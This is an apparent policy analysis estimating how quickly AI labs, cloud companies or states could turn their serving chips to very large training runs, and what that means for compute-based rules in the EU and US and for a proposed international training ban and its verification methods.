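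The values of e come from the earlier estimates for DiLoCo, with four sites for the laboratory, eight for the cloud company and sixteen for the state. Each of the state's sixteen groups would need about 530,000 H100e, more than any single site had at the end of 2025, so the state would have to join neighbouring sites by fibre. The low value of 0.4 for the state is a guess, because nobody has tested the method near this scale.

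SpaceX had problems with network delays and mismatched chips when it connected Colossus 1 to its other data centres, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Constantin (2026), *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1* adds that the other two sites were more than 16 km away and that outdated network equipment made the delays worse. Light crosses 16 km of fibre in 80 microseconds, about the delay that Meta's network tolerates between buildings, so distance was probably not the main obstacle.

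The low and high cases are extremes, because they require every factor to be low or high at once. If the errors in the four factors are independent, the laboratory's result is more likely to lie between 5 × 10²⁶ and 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The errors may not be independent, since a poorly prepared operator would tend to do badly on a, e and u together.

### Utilisation in large runs

Several published runs support a utilisation of about 0.35, but none of them used more than about 16,000 chips. Llama 3's training ran at 0.40 on 16,384 H100s, or at least 0.36 after allowing for stoppages. DeepSeek-V3's training processed 1,540 tokens per second per chip with 37 billion active parameters, which works out to 0.35 of the chip's 16-bit speed. *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.35 for a mixture of experts with 1,040 billion parameters on 12,288 chips. The paper's total speed implies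 that each chip was about half as fast as an H100, so the cluster amounted to roughly 6,000 H100e.

Training in 8-bit formats could achieve somewhat higher utilisation. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 3.68 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per H100 for DeepSeek-V3's design, which is 0.37 of the chip's peak 16-bit speed. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 processed about three times as many tokens per chip. Because a GB200 counts as 2.5 H100e, its utilisation on the same scale would be about 0.45, the value in the high case. However, these tests forced tokens to spread evenly across the experts, which does not happen in a real run.

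Uneven loads are a particular risk for an operator in a hurry. Zhai and colleagues found that in 2.9 per cent of training steps, too many tokens went to a few experts, sometimes enough to overflow a chip's memory and crash the run. On 512 chips, utilisation fell from 30.0 to 24.6 per cent with settings that left enough spare memory to prevent such crashes. A hurried operator would probably choose these safer settings.

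A run's speed also depends on which machines it uses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a utilisation target of 40 per cent, but says that assigning machines at random on a 512-chip cluster can make a job two to three times slower, because the job's traffic congests the network. An operator should therefore clear whole blocks of neighbouring machines instead of taking whichever are idle.

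Reflection AI achieved much lower utilisation on 6,144 of Nvidia's B300 chips, equivalent to about 14,000 H100e. Utilisation in pre-training was 21 per cent in steady operation and 18 per cent including the slow periods after restarts. The final model kept the steps from 77 per cent of the run's 21.9 days, so the chips delivered about 14 per cent of their rated speed overall. Utilisation fell to 13.7 and 7.7 per cent in later stages on longer texts, though the company does not count the arithmetic that relates tokens to each other.

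Restarts would be a bigger problem in a larger pool. Reflection AI's run restarted 103 times, about once every 4.7 hours. Training took a median of 9.7 minutes to resume and another 34 minutes to return to 90 per cent of full speed. In the central laboratory case, each of four sites would contribute the equivalent of about 81,000 B300s. At the same rate of interruptions per chip, a site would stop every 21 minutes and never get back to full speed. The run would therefore need software that lets unaffected copies of the model continue training.

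Preparation can remove many of these losses. Before the last fifth of the run, Reflection AI relaunched it with better fault detection and a different schedule for saving progress. The share of productive time rose from 73 to 92 per cent.

The low case uses 0.15, close to Reflection AI's overall result and a little above the 11 per cent that The Information reported for xAI's whole fleet.

### Time to reach each level

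Laws and proposed agreements impose duties or bans at some of the levels below. The times are for the laboratory and count from when the run reaches a steady speed.

| Compute reached | Low case | Central case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 days | 14 hours | 6.5 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 41 days | 5.7 days | 2.7 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 206 days | 28 days | 14 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | over a year | 57 days | 27 days |

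In the central case, a typical laboratory would take far longer to prepare its fleet than to pass 10²⁶ FLOP once the fleet was ready. The cloud company would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 28 days, and the government would reach it in about a week.

### Which factor matters most

The next table changes one factor at a time and keeps the laboratory's other central values.

| Factor | Range | FLOP in the run |
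|---|---|---|
| Utilisation, u | 0.15–0.45 | 0.7–2.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Efficiency across sites, e | 0.50–0.92 | 1.0–1.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Usable share of chips, a | 0.60–0.95 | 1.1–1.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Serving fleet, end of 2025 | 0.63–1.1 million H100e | 1.2–2.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Serving fleet, end of 2026 (projected) | 2.3–3.5 million H100e | 4.2–6.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Length of run | 30–180 days | 0.5–3.2 × 10²⁷ |

For a given fleet and length of run, utilisation has the largest effect on the size of the run, which triples between the low and high utilisation values. The date matters even more, since the fleet projected for the end of 2026 would allow a run about three to four times as large as a year earlier.

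### Comparison with recent training runs

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Someone may have trained a larger model without disclosing it, because developers of closed models have published little about their training compute since early 2025.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes that the largest runs grow 4.6-fold a year, close to the fivefold trend mentioned earlier. At fivefold growth, a run of 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP would be expected about nine months after Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, so a developer may have completed one in 2026 without disclosing it. On the same trend, a run the size of the state's central case would be expected about two years after Grok 4.

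Single sites can now also support runs of this size. Using all 690,000 H100e at New Carlisle in March 2026 for 90 days, at a utilisation of 0.35, would provide about 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly more than the laboratory could have got from its scattered serving fleet a few months earlier.

### Stopping research or waiting instead

OpenAI would have reached about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, with the same values of a, e and u, if it had put its research chips, the other half of its fleet, on one run at the end of 2025. Adding the serving fleet would at most have doubled this. The gain would more likely have been about 1.75-fold, because spreading the run over eight sites instead of four lowers e from 0.8 to 0.7.

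If a laboratory uses a share s of its chips for serving, diverting them to training can multiply its largest possible run by at most 1 ÷ (1 − s). At Anthropic, where serving took about a third of compute spending in early 2026, the limit is 1.5. AI 2027 expected the leading company to use only about a fifth of its computing for outside customers by the end of 2027, which would lower the limit to 1.25. The reserve is more useful to Google, whose 2 million H100e could roughly triple the largest run possible on DeepMind's research chips alone.

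Diverting the serving fleet looks more impressive when compared with the runs laboratories normally carry out. OpenAI's final runs in 2025 used an average of 85,000 H100e, as estimated earlier, or about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP every 90 days. That is a seventh of what the diverted fleet could do in the same time. The final runs' total for the whole year would be a little over half of the fleet's 90-day output.

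Stopping research would delay the laboratory's next model. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that experiments are essential before a developer commits to a long and expensive run.

Waiting is often better than diverting the serving fleet. At the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, computing capacity doubles every six months. After half a year, OpenAI's research chips alone could do what its whole fleet can do now, and the company would avoid losing about $5 billion in revenue to a 90-day diversion. Because switching the fleet takes time, diverting it saves only about four or five months compared with waiting.

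A laboratory can also double a run's compute by training for twice as long. According to Epoch AI, longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer after 2027, developers may spread them over more clusters instead, which would make serving sites more useful for training.

Waiting does not help a laboratory with a deadline, such as a rival's expected launch or a national emergency. It also fails if a war or export ban stops chip deliveries, or if a power shortage or legal limit prevents new sites from opening. In these cases, the serving fleet is the largest source of additional chips that the laboratory already controls.

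Even without such a shock, laboratories may have to wait longer for their computing to grow. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the world's stock of chips, which they cannot do forever. If their joint share is 20 per cent, and their computing quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will use about 80 per cent of the total within five years. Their growth would then depend on how fast the industry makes chips. Computing that triples each year takes almost eight months to double, while at twofold annual growth it takes a year.

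A government gains more from pooling than any single company because it can combine chips that normally belong to competitors. In the central case, its run is about eight times as large as the laboratory's, and a laboratory growing fourfold a year would need about 18 months to reach that size.

### What a larger run buys

Extra compute improves a model slowly. If the rate in the DiLoCo study by Charles and colleagues held for much larger models, a run three times the size of Grok 4's would lower the loss by about 4 per cent, and the state's run would lower it by about a tenth. Even those gains depend on good training methods. Transformer notes that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, although xAI had pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model. Some observers suspect that it lacked other laboratories' algorithmic improvements. The supply of text is another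 limit. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model trained with 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 73 trillion tokens, three times as many as Reflection AI used, and the state's run would need more than 200 trillion.

Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage of text. Reflection AI ran it for four weeks on about 10,500 GB300 chips and found that results were still improving at the end. But at a utilisation of 0.10, the laboratory would get only about 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in its 90 days, slightly less than Grok 4 used.

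## What would a sudden run mean for rules based on training compute?

A laboratory that switched its serving fleet to training could pass the European Union's compute threshold within a day and California's within a week. The EU requires notice within two weeks of a developer knowing that it will pass the threshold, so a well-prepared laboratory could pass both thresholds before its notice was due. A laboratory that was slower to prepare would have to report before it started training. The rules already cover nearly all the companies able to do this, so a sudden run would mainly shorten the warning that officials get.

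### The laws and their triggers

Legislators chose training compute partly because developers can estimate it before they have a model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that compute was the most suitable measure for identifying models that need oversight, because it correlates with capability and risk.

| Rule | Threshold | What it applies to | What triggers the duty | Main deadline |
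|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | the model, through the company that markets it | passing the threshold, or knowing the model will pass it | notice within two weeks |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | the developer | training such a model, or starting to | safety report by release, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | the developer | much the same as in California | incident reports within 72 hours |
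| US executive order, 2023–2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or a cluster of 10²⁰ FLOP per second | the run and the hardware | training or planning to train, or possessing the cluster | continuing reports |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to give notice "without delay" and within two weeks.

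The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when the two weeks start. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A developer should estimate the total compute before its main pre-training run begins, because it has to plan the run and set aside chips anyway. If the estimate is over the threshold, it must notify the Commission. If not, it must monitor its compute and give notice if the expected total rises above the threshold.

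These duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. Under the guidelines, this includes a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a service it sells. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that in-house models are exempt. But the Act excludes models used only for research before release, so it could be unclear for months whether the duties apply to a model from a sudden run.

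California's law applies to "frontier developers". According to the codified text on Counsel Stack, the definition includes anyone who has started training a model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute. A company therefore comes under the law on the first day of a large run. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

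SB 53 doesn't require anyone to report that a run has passed 10²⁶ FLOP. The law relies on written safety frameworks, public disclosure and incident reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, normally every three months, so a 90-day run could start and finish between two summaries.

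New York's law is similar. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers must register with the state starting in November, before the main duties begin.

### The 2023 rule on clusters

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report planned as well as current training above 10²⁶ FLOP. It also required them to report large computing clusters, regardless of location or use. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

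A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 Gb/s, and could in theory do 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. That takes about 101,000 H100e at 16-bit precision or about 51,000 at 8-bit, and the order did not specify which precision to use.

Because the test was theoretical capacity, a site that had only served users could still qualify. Serving sites with a back-end network of 400 Gb/s per chip would clearly have met the networking condition. For sites with only a front-end network of 200 Gb/s per eight-chip server, the answer depends on whether bandwidth is counted per server or per chip, since each server exceeds the 100 Gb/s threshold but each chip has only 25 Gb/s. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed raising the threshold to 300 Gb/s, which would have excluded the sites with only a front-end network. The same proposal,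 which never became final, would have required quarterly notice of large training runs planned for the next six months.

An operator could have stayed below the limit by spreading its chips over many sites. If OpenAI's 870,000 H100e were split evenly over twenty sites, each would have 43,500, which is below the limit at either precision. But a training run across that many sites would waste much of its computing. With eight equal sites, a more practical number, each would have 109,000 H100e, and the company would have had to report all eight sites. The government would then have known how much capacity the company had and where, but not when the company switched it from serving to training.

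### Deadlines and crossing times

The next table uses the earlier estimates for a laboratory with OpenAI's serving fleet at the end of 2025, with days counted from the decision to divert the fleet. If the laboratory knew from the start that the run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have to notify the Commission by day 14 in every case.

| Operator | Steady training begins | Run passes 10²⁵ FLOP | Run passes 10²⁶ FLOP |
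|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared, fastest | day 4 | day 5 | day 10 |
| Prepared, slowest | day 16 | day 17 | day 22 |
| Typical laboratory | day 21–70 | day 22–71 | day 27–76 |
| Improvising | day 42–150 | day 43–151 | day 48–156 |

Only the fastest operator passes the threshold before its notice is due. By day 14 its run would have used about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 18 times the EU threshold. The other operators could pass 10²⁵ FLOP somewhat earlier than the table shows, because they would already be training while engineers tuned the system. Even at a utilisation of 0.11, the fleet would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in less than two days. For a typical laboratory, however, notice would arrive at least several days before the run passed the threshold.

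The outcome is worse if a laboratory can claim that it didn't expect to pass the threshold. Suppose it plans a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then adds its serving fleet. If the two weeks begin only when the run passes 10²⁵, the run could reach 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the deadline. A cloud company could reach about 5 × 10²⁶, the size of Grok 4's run. The guidelines should prevent most of this delay, because the laboratory would have to revise its estimate when it decided to add the chips. The Commission would need internal records to prove when the laboratory made that decision.

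Developers' estimates of training compute may be off by up to 30 per cent. In a normal run, that margin could equal a day or more of training near the threshold, but the diverted fleet would do the same work in about four hours.

A duty to report planned training works better against a sudden run than a duty to report completed training, because even a prepared operator must first choose a model design, reserve sites and test the pool. But a duty to report planned training would not cover contingency plans. A laboratory could rehearse a diversion four times a year without deciding to carry one out, so it would have no planned run to report.

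Early notice also has little value if nobody can act on it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission has since begun using its powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 29 August and asking some developers about security and outside evaluations of their models.

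Since 2 August the Commission can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For OpenAI, with annualised revenue of about $50 billion in late 2026, 3 per cent would be $1.5 billion. Diverting its whole serving fleet to training for 30 days would already cost it $4.1 billion in sales, so the fine alone might not deter it. The Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the European market could be a stronger deterrent, because the company would presumably want to sell the model it had trained.

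### More training for an existing model

A developer could avoid a new notice by continuing to train a model it has already reported. The guidelines treat everything done to a model after its main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and they set no second, higher threshold for another notice. A developer could therefore report a model at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and continue training it to 10²⁷ FLOP without another notice, although it would have to keep its risk assessment up to date.

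The extra training could be reinforcement learning on the serving machines. The EU counts much of the compute for that work. A developer that generates private training data must include the compute for every sample, even those it discards. It can leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of separate models that score the answers.

The EU threshold is also low by current standards. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to raising it. Most new models from a leading laboratory will require notice anyway, so officials will learn little from a notice unless they pay attention to the compute estimate it contains. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would make each notice more informative.

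### Companies already under the rules

The strongest reason not to worry about these gaps is that only a company with a huge business has a huge serving fleet. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI have all probably trained or begun training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and each is part of a company with revenue far above $500 million. A sudden run would therefore not change their status in California, and they already have safety frameworks that apply to their next model.

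A company below California's revenue line of $500 million a year is unlikely to be able to carry out a fast run of 10²⁶ FLOP on its own serving chips. A company earning $2.60 per H100e-hour, as OpenAI did at the end of 2025, would reach that line with a serving fleet of about 22,000 H100e. Those chips would need about six months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, even if they were all at one site.

A sudden run would still give officials less warning. At the average rate of OpenAI's final runs in 2025, a run would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but the diverted fleet would take less than six. Officials can also watch a new data centre being built over many months, whereas a diversion uses existing buildings. How much this matters depends on what officials would do with the extra time. SB 53 gives California no power to approve or stop a run, so a few more weeks of warning would change little there.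 In the EU, where the Commission can evaluate models before release, officials would have less time to prepare.

### Cloud companies and their customers

A sudden run could bring some companies under these rules for the first time. A cloud company may control hundreds of thousands of chips without having trained a model above either threshold. Under California law, it would become a frontier developer when it started a large run of its own. If it only hosted a customer's run, the customer would normally be responsible. The EU guidelines likewise place the duties on the company that commissions a model and markets it, even if another firm develops it.

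At the central values for utilisation and usable chips, a customer with 100,000 H100e at one site would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about four days and 10²⁶ in 39. At $3 per H100e-hour, the larger run would cost about $280 million, which a start-up with rich investors and little revenue could afford. Under California's rules, the start-up would count as a frontier developer, but its low revenue would exempt it from the extra duties placed on large frontier developers.

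Under the guidelines, a company that serves an open-weight model and trains it further counts as the provider of a new model once it has used more than a third of the original training compute. For the largest Llama 3 model, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the customer with 100,000 H100e could reach in five days. If the company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original took, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

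The customer could also divide its run among several cloud companies. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this "compute structuring" and argue that methods such as DiLoCo make it much easier. If a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP were split equally among eight companies, each would see only a job of about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the California threshold. The law would still apply to the run because it counts the total.

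Kryś and colleagues distinguish a diverted serving fleet from decentralised training, in which many volunteers contribute machines and nobody is in charge. A regulator can hold the fleet's single operator responsible, but decentralised training may have no such operator, and officials might have no obvious way to shut it down.

Cloud companies could look for split runs by comparing how much data each customer sends and where it goes, but they would have to share that information with each other. Kryś and colleagues judge that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is too slow, and note that a customer could delay its exchanges to disguise the pattern. Very large runs would be harder to hide because they would send much more data between sites than serving text requires. At about four bytes per token, serving ten trillion tokens of text a day requires less than 4 Gb/s, while the 72-trillion-parameter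 model discussed earlier would need about 360 Gb/s between sites even with DiLoCo. Images, video and customers' other data would make the difference less obvious.

The paper leaves open how likely anyone is to try this. It also stresses that low-communication training does not reduce the number of chips a run needs, so the largest companies keep their advantage and export controls on chips remain useful.

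### Using the fleet without training

A serving fleet can also make a model more capable by spending more compute on each answer, without changing the model's weights. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that this weakens any rule based on training compute. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times as much compute per answer and performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

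Ord cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference compute can be worth 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. Four such increases would be worth 81 to 10,000 times as much, so his thousandfold example is within the range. But the example is optimistic, because he also notes that the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases.

The size of the fleet limits how widely a company could use more compute per answer. If each answer takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks. That would still be enough for a few important tasks, such as a cyberattack or a research problem, and the company would not cross any training threshold.

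Ord does not recommend abandoning compute thresholds, because models with the most training also benefit from extra inference. He considers a lower threshold for models tuned to reason at length, but this would complicate the rules and make the dividing line less clear. He also considers regulating models by their tested capabilities. The EU can already designate a model on that basis, but California would have to change its law. Tests would also come too late to warn of a run, because there must already be a model to test.

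### Ways to close the gap

The simplest change would be to require operators to register their computing capacity, whatever its use. The 2023 order provides a model, although a new rule should count each operator's total capacity instead of judging each site separately. Officials could then estimate in advance how large a run each company could carry out. The register would need frequent updates, because a fleet that grows fourfold a year is 40 per cent larger after three months. Companies would object to disclosing sites that thieves or foreign governments might target. Officials also could not tell from the register that a run had begun.

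Cloud companies could report large customers. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required operators of computing clusters to have written procedures for customers who use very large amounts of compute, according to LegiPlex's summary. The requirement covered customers using enough compute to train a covered model, so it could have applied to a customer who was only serving users. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and a California State Assembly analysis describes a later bill, SB 53, as "much narrower than its predecessor".

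Reports of this kind would help most with customers who have never trained a large model. The main drawback of the reports is the loss of confidentiality, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with some of the companies whose activity they would report. The threshold is also hard to set. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per customer would miss the eight-way split, but a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover many ordinary businesses, since a customer with 10,000 H100e could reach it in 39 days.

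A third possibility is to require notice when a company moves a large part of its fleet from serving to training, which none of the laws above does. The notice could be due when the company first tests the machines as one pool. For a prepared operator, that would be 3 to 12 days before the run reached a steady speed. Companies such as DeepSeek already move machines every night, so a rule that covered every move would produce many useless reports. The rule might instead cover a single job that used more than 100,000 H100e, or a transfer that lasted longer than a week. Rehearsals would then require notice too, and officials would learn which companies were prepared for a fast switch.

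Lawmakers could also attach more duties to the developer and fewer to each run. Ord thinks this approach may deserve more support if companies keep their best models in-house, and he suggests requiring them to disclose their current capabilities and near-term plans. A company that already reported regularly on its computing and safety measures would have less to explain when it began a sudden run. But someone must first decide which developers to include. If the choice depends on past training runs, the rules would miss a cloud company with a million chips and no large model of its own until it started training one.

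## Could serving fleets be used to break out of an international limit on training?

Yes. If an agreement banned large training runs but let companies keep serving users, a permitted fleet of 100,000 H100e could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP about eight hours after it started training. It would need five and a half months to match the largest known run, which would give other countries more time to respond. A government that pooled its whole country's chips could match that run in days or weeks. The agreement would therefore depend on proof that serving fleets were not being used for training, and most of the technical methods for proving this are still designs or prototypes.

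### Breakout time in nuclear arms control

Breakout time is the time between deciding to violate a limit and achieving the forbidden result. In nuclear arms control, that result is usually enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons, and reactor fuel has already been through more than half of the enrichment needed for weapons-grade uranium. A country's breakout time therefore gets shorter as its civilian programme grows. The 2015 nuclear agreement aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year by limiting both its centrifuges and its enriched uranium.

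Serving fleets are like centrifuges in that the same machines can do both permitted and forbidden work. The weights of an existing model are a little like reactor fuel, because a violator can continue training them instead of starting from nothing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) applies the term "breakout time" to AI, using it to mean the time from when a group starts trying to create a superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks) until it succeeds.

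AI differs from uranium enrichment in several ways, most of which make it harder to control. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is, but training produces a file of weights, which a violator can copy. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, whereas physicists know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs. The fleet that trained a model can also start running it at once, while a country with enough uranium still has to build a weapon. However, a large data centre is easier to stop than a buried enrichment plant, because it needs a lot of electricity and is hard to hide.

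### A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft treaty is the fullest proposal of its kind. It would put the United States and China in charge of a coalition open to all countries, and would set three limits on training:

- Developers could not train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
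- They could not add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to a model that existed before the agreement.
- They would need approval for any run above 10²² FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve it in writing at the site, after the developer had shown its code and data to the coalition's technical staff.

The 10²⁴ limit is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and because better methods will make models trained with the same compute more capable.

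Governments would also have to register every cluster larger than 16 H100e, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would have 120 days to complete the register and would update it at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, and keep running existing models for users. The coalition would monitor chip production and could cap it to prevent a country from building up capacity for a fast breakout. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

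The 16 H100e threshold protects against small unregistered clusters. By the proposal's calculation, 16 H100s training in 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold does not slow a registered fleet, which may be thousands of times larger.

### How long a permitted fleet would need

With the symbols used earlier for the size of a run,

breakout time = time to switch the fleet + FLOP needed ÷ (N × P × a × u × e)

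At a utilisation of 0.35, 100,000 H100e at one site do about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. They would pass the threshold for approval in five minutes and the limit on further training of an existing model in 48 minutes. The table gives training times for larger amounts of compute. It uses the central values given earlier for fleets spread over several sites and leaves out the time needed to switch from serving to training.

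| Fleet | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e at one site | 8 hours | 33 days | 167 days |
| OpenAI's serving fleet, end of 2025 (870,000 H100e) | 1.4 hours | 5.7 days | 28 days |
| China's chips, end of 2025 (1.4–1.9 million H100e) | 43–58 minutes | 3–4 days | 15–20 days |
| Chips of the five largest American owners, end of 2025 (10 million H100e) | 10 minutes | 16 hours | 3.4 days |

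Even a prepared operator would need 4 to 16 days to switch a large fleet to training, by the earlier estimates, which is much longer than eight hours. But a violator would not need a large fleet to pass 10²⁴ FLOP. A group of 8,000 H100e, half the size of the cluster that trained Llama 3, would reach that total in about four days and be much easier to set up.

The treaty's inspections would be slow by comparison. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any registered cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. In that time, 100,000 H100e could do 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so only inspectors or instruments already at the site could detect such a run before it broke the ban.

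A violator that had just passed 10²⁴ FLOP would still have gained little, because many existing models used far more. To get a clearly better model, it would probably have to match or exceed the largest past runs, or add a large amount of training to an existing model. The ban could not stop a fast violator from passing the threshold. Its main value would be to make the violation clear long before a single company's fleet could produce a better model than those already in use.

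### Evidence that a fleet is only serving

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that the work an operator declares is permitted and took place as described. They must also check that there is no undeclared work, in known data centres or hidden ones. The paper concludes that states could eventually do both with six largely independent kinds of evidence. Three are technical: features built into chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work.

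Baker and colleagues designed these checks for activity using thousands of chips for several months. At a utilisation of 0.35, 5,000 H100e would do about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, 13 times MIRI's limit. Methods that rely on sampling and approximate measurement may therefore detect a run the size of Grok 4's but miss one slightly over the limit.

The table lists the main measures. The entries for cost and readiness are partly judgements, because there are few published cost figures.

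| Measure | What it observes | Main cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | number, type and location of chips | disclosure of sensitive sites | usable now for large sites |
| Inspectors, interviews, whistleblowers | equipment, cabling, what staff know | foreign access to private and state sites | usable now, reliability uncertain |
| Power and activity sensors | how hard chips work, and in what pattern | equipment at every site | tested on research data |
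| Network limits | traffic between racks | slower serving of some large models | about a year |
| Re-running sampled answers | whether answers come from the declared model | extra chips that both sides trust | prototypes |
| Accounting for total work | whether users' requests explain the chips' time or memory | little room for idle chips | not yet demonstrated |
| Features built into chips | the chips' own record of their work | new or modified chips | two to five years |

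A register of clusters shows how large a breakout could be, but not whether one has begun. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), governments would very likely know about large clusters, but it is less certain that they would find small secret ones. Low-communication training could weaken a register based on speed alone, so a later MIRI study, Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), recommends that registration rules also account for a cluster's memory.

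Resident inspectors have many precedents. According to Scher and colleagues, the American nuclear regulator keeps two at each commercial power plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could also start soon, though Baker and colleagues warn that the value of these methods depends on how many people are involved and how loyal those people are. Converting a large serving fleet takes many engineers and usually weeks of testing, so it would be harder to keep secret than a small project.

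Sensors can monitor power use and network traffic continuously, and software can learn to recognise training from these readings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports 95 per cent accuracy in telling AI training apart from other computing on one research dataset. That is too low for an automatic alarm. If the software wrongly flagged 5 per cent of permitted jobs, a site with 1,000 such jobs a day would produce about 50 false alarms a day. The result is also little evidence of how well the software would detect training by an operator trying to avoid notice. Sensors would be more useful for deciding which sites inspectors should visit.

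### Limits on the network

Inspectors could also limit the network that training depends on, instead of interpreting what the chips are doing. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers removing the fast cables between racks, or capping each rack's traffic at about 100 kilobytes per second. The text that a serving fleet processes takes little bandwidth. Google's whole fleet handles about 480 trillion tokens a month, or about 20 kilobytes per second for every 100 H100e. According to the essay, governments could probably introduce either measure securely with a year's notice.

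The disruption to serving depends on how the operator serves its models. A model as large as DeepSeek-V3 does not fit on one eight-chip H100 server, so serving it would become much slower. A newer rack with 72 chips could hold the whole model and would lose less speed. Operators that separate prefill from decode would have to reorganise their fleets. A cap of 100 kilobytes per second would also rule out most work with images and video.

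In return, breakout by ordinary synchronous training would take far longer. A 72-chip rack of GB200s (180 H100e) would need about six months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP alone. If inspectors also removed the switches and cables, a violator would first have to replace them, which would probably take three to nine months by the earlier estimate for a full retrofit. But some training methods need little communication, so the essay concludes that network limits alone might hardly slow training, and that inspectors would also need a strong check on what the chips compute.

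### Checks on the answers

One such check is to re-run a sample of the fleet's work. Devices on the network record users' requests and the answers. Inspectors then run some of those requests through the declared model on chips that both sides trust, and compare the results. Re-running one request in a hundred would take roughly 1 per cent as much computing power as the fleet has, or about 8,700 H100e for OpenAI's serving fleet at the end of 2025.

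The comparison is not exact, because small differences in how chips round numbers can change an answer. According to the essay, current prototypes leave about 1 per cent of the output traffic unverified, and a reliable check would have to reduce that to 0.01 per cent. Each government would also suspect recording devices made by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway to deal with this suspicion, but the gateway is so far only a schematic design and does not address undeclared chips.

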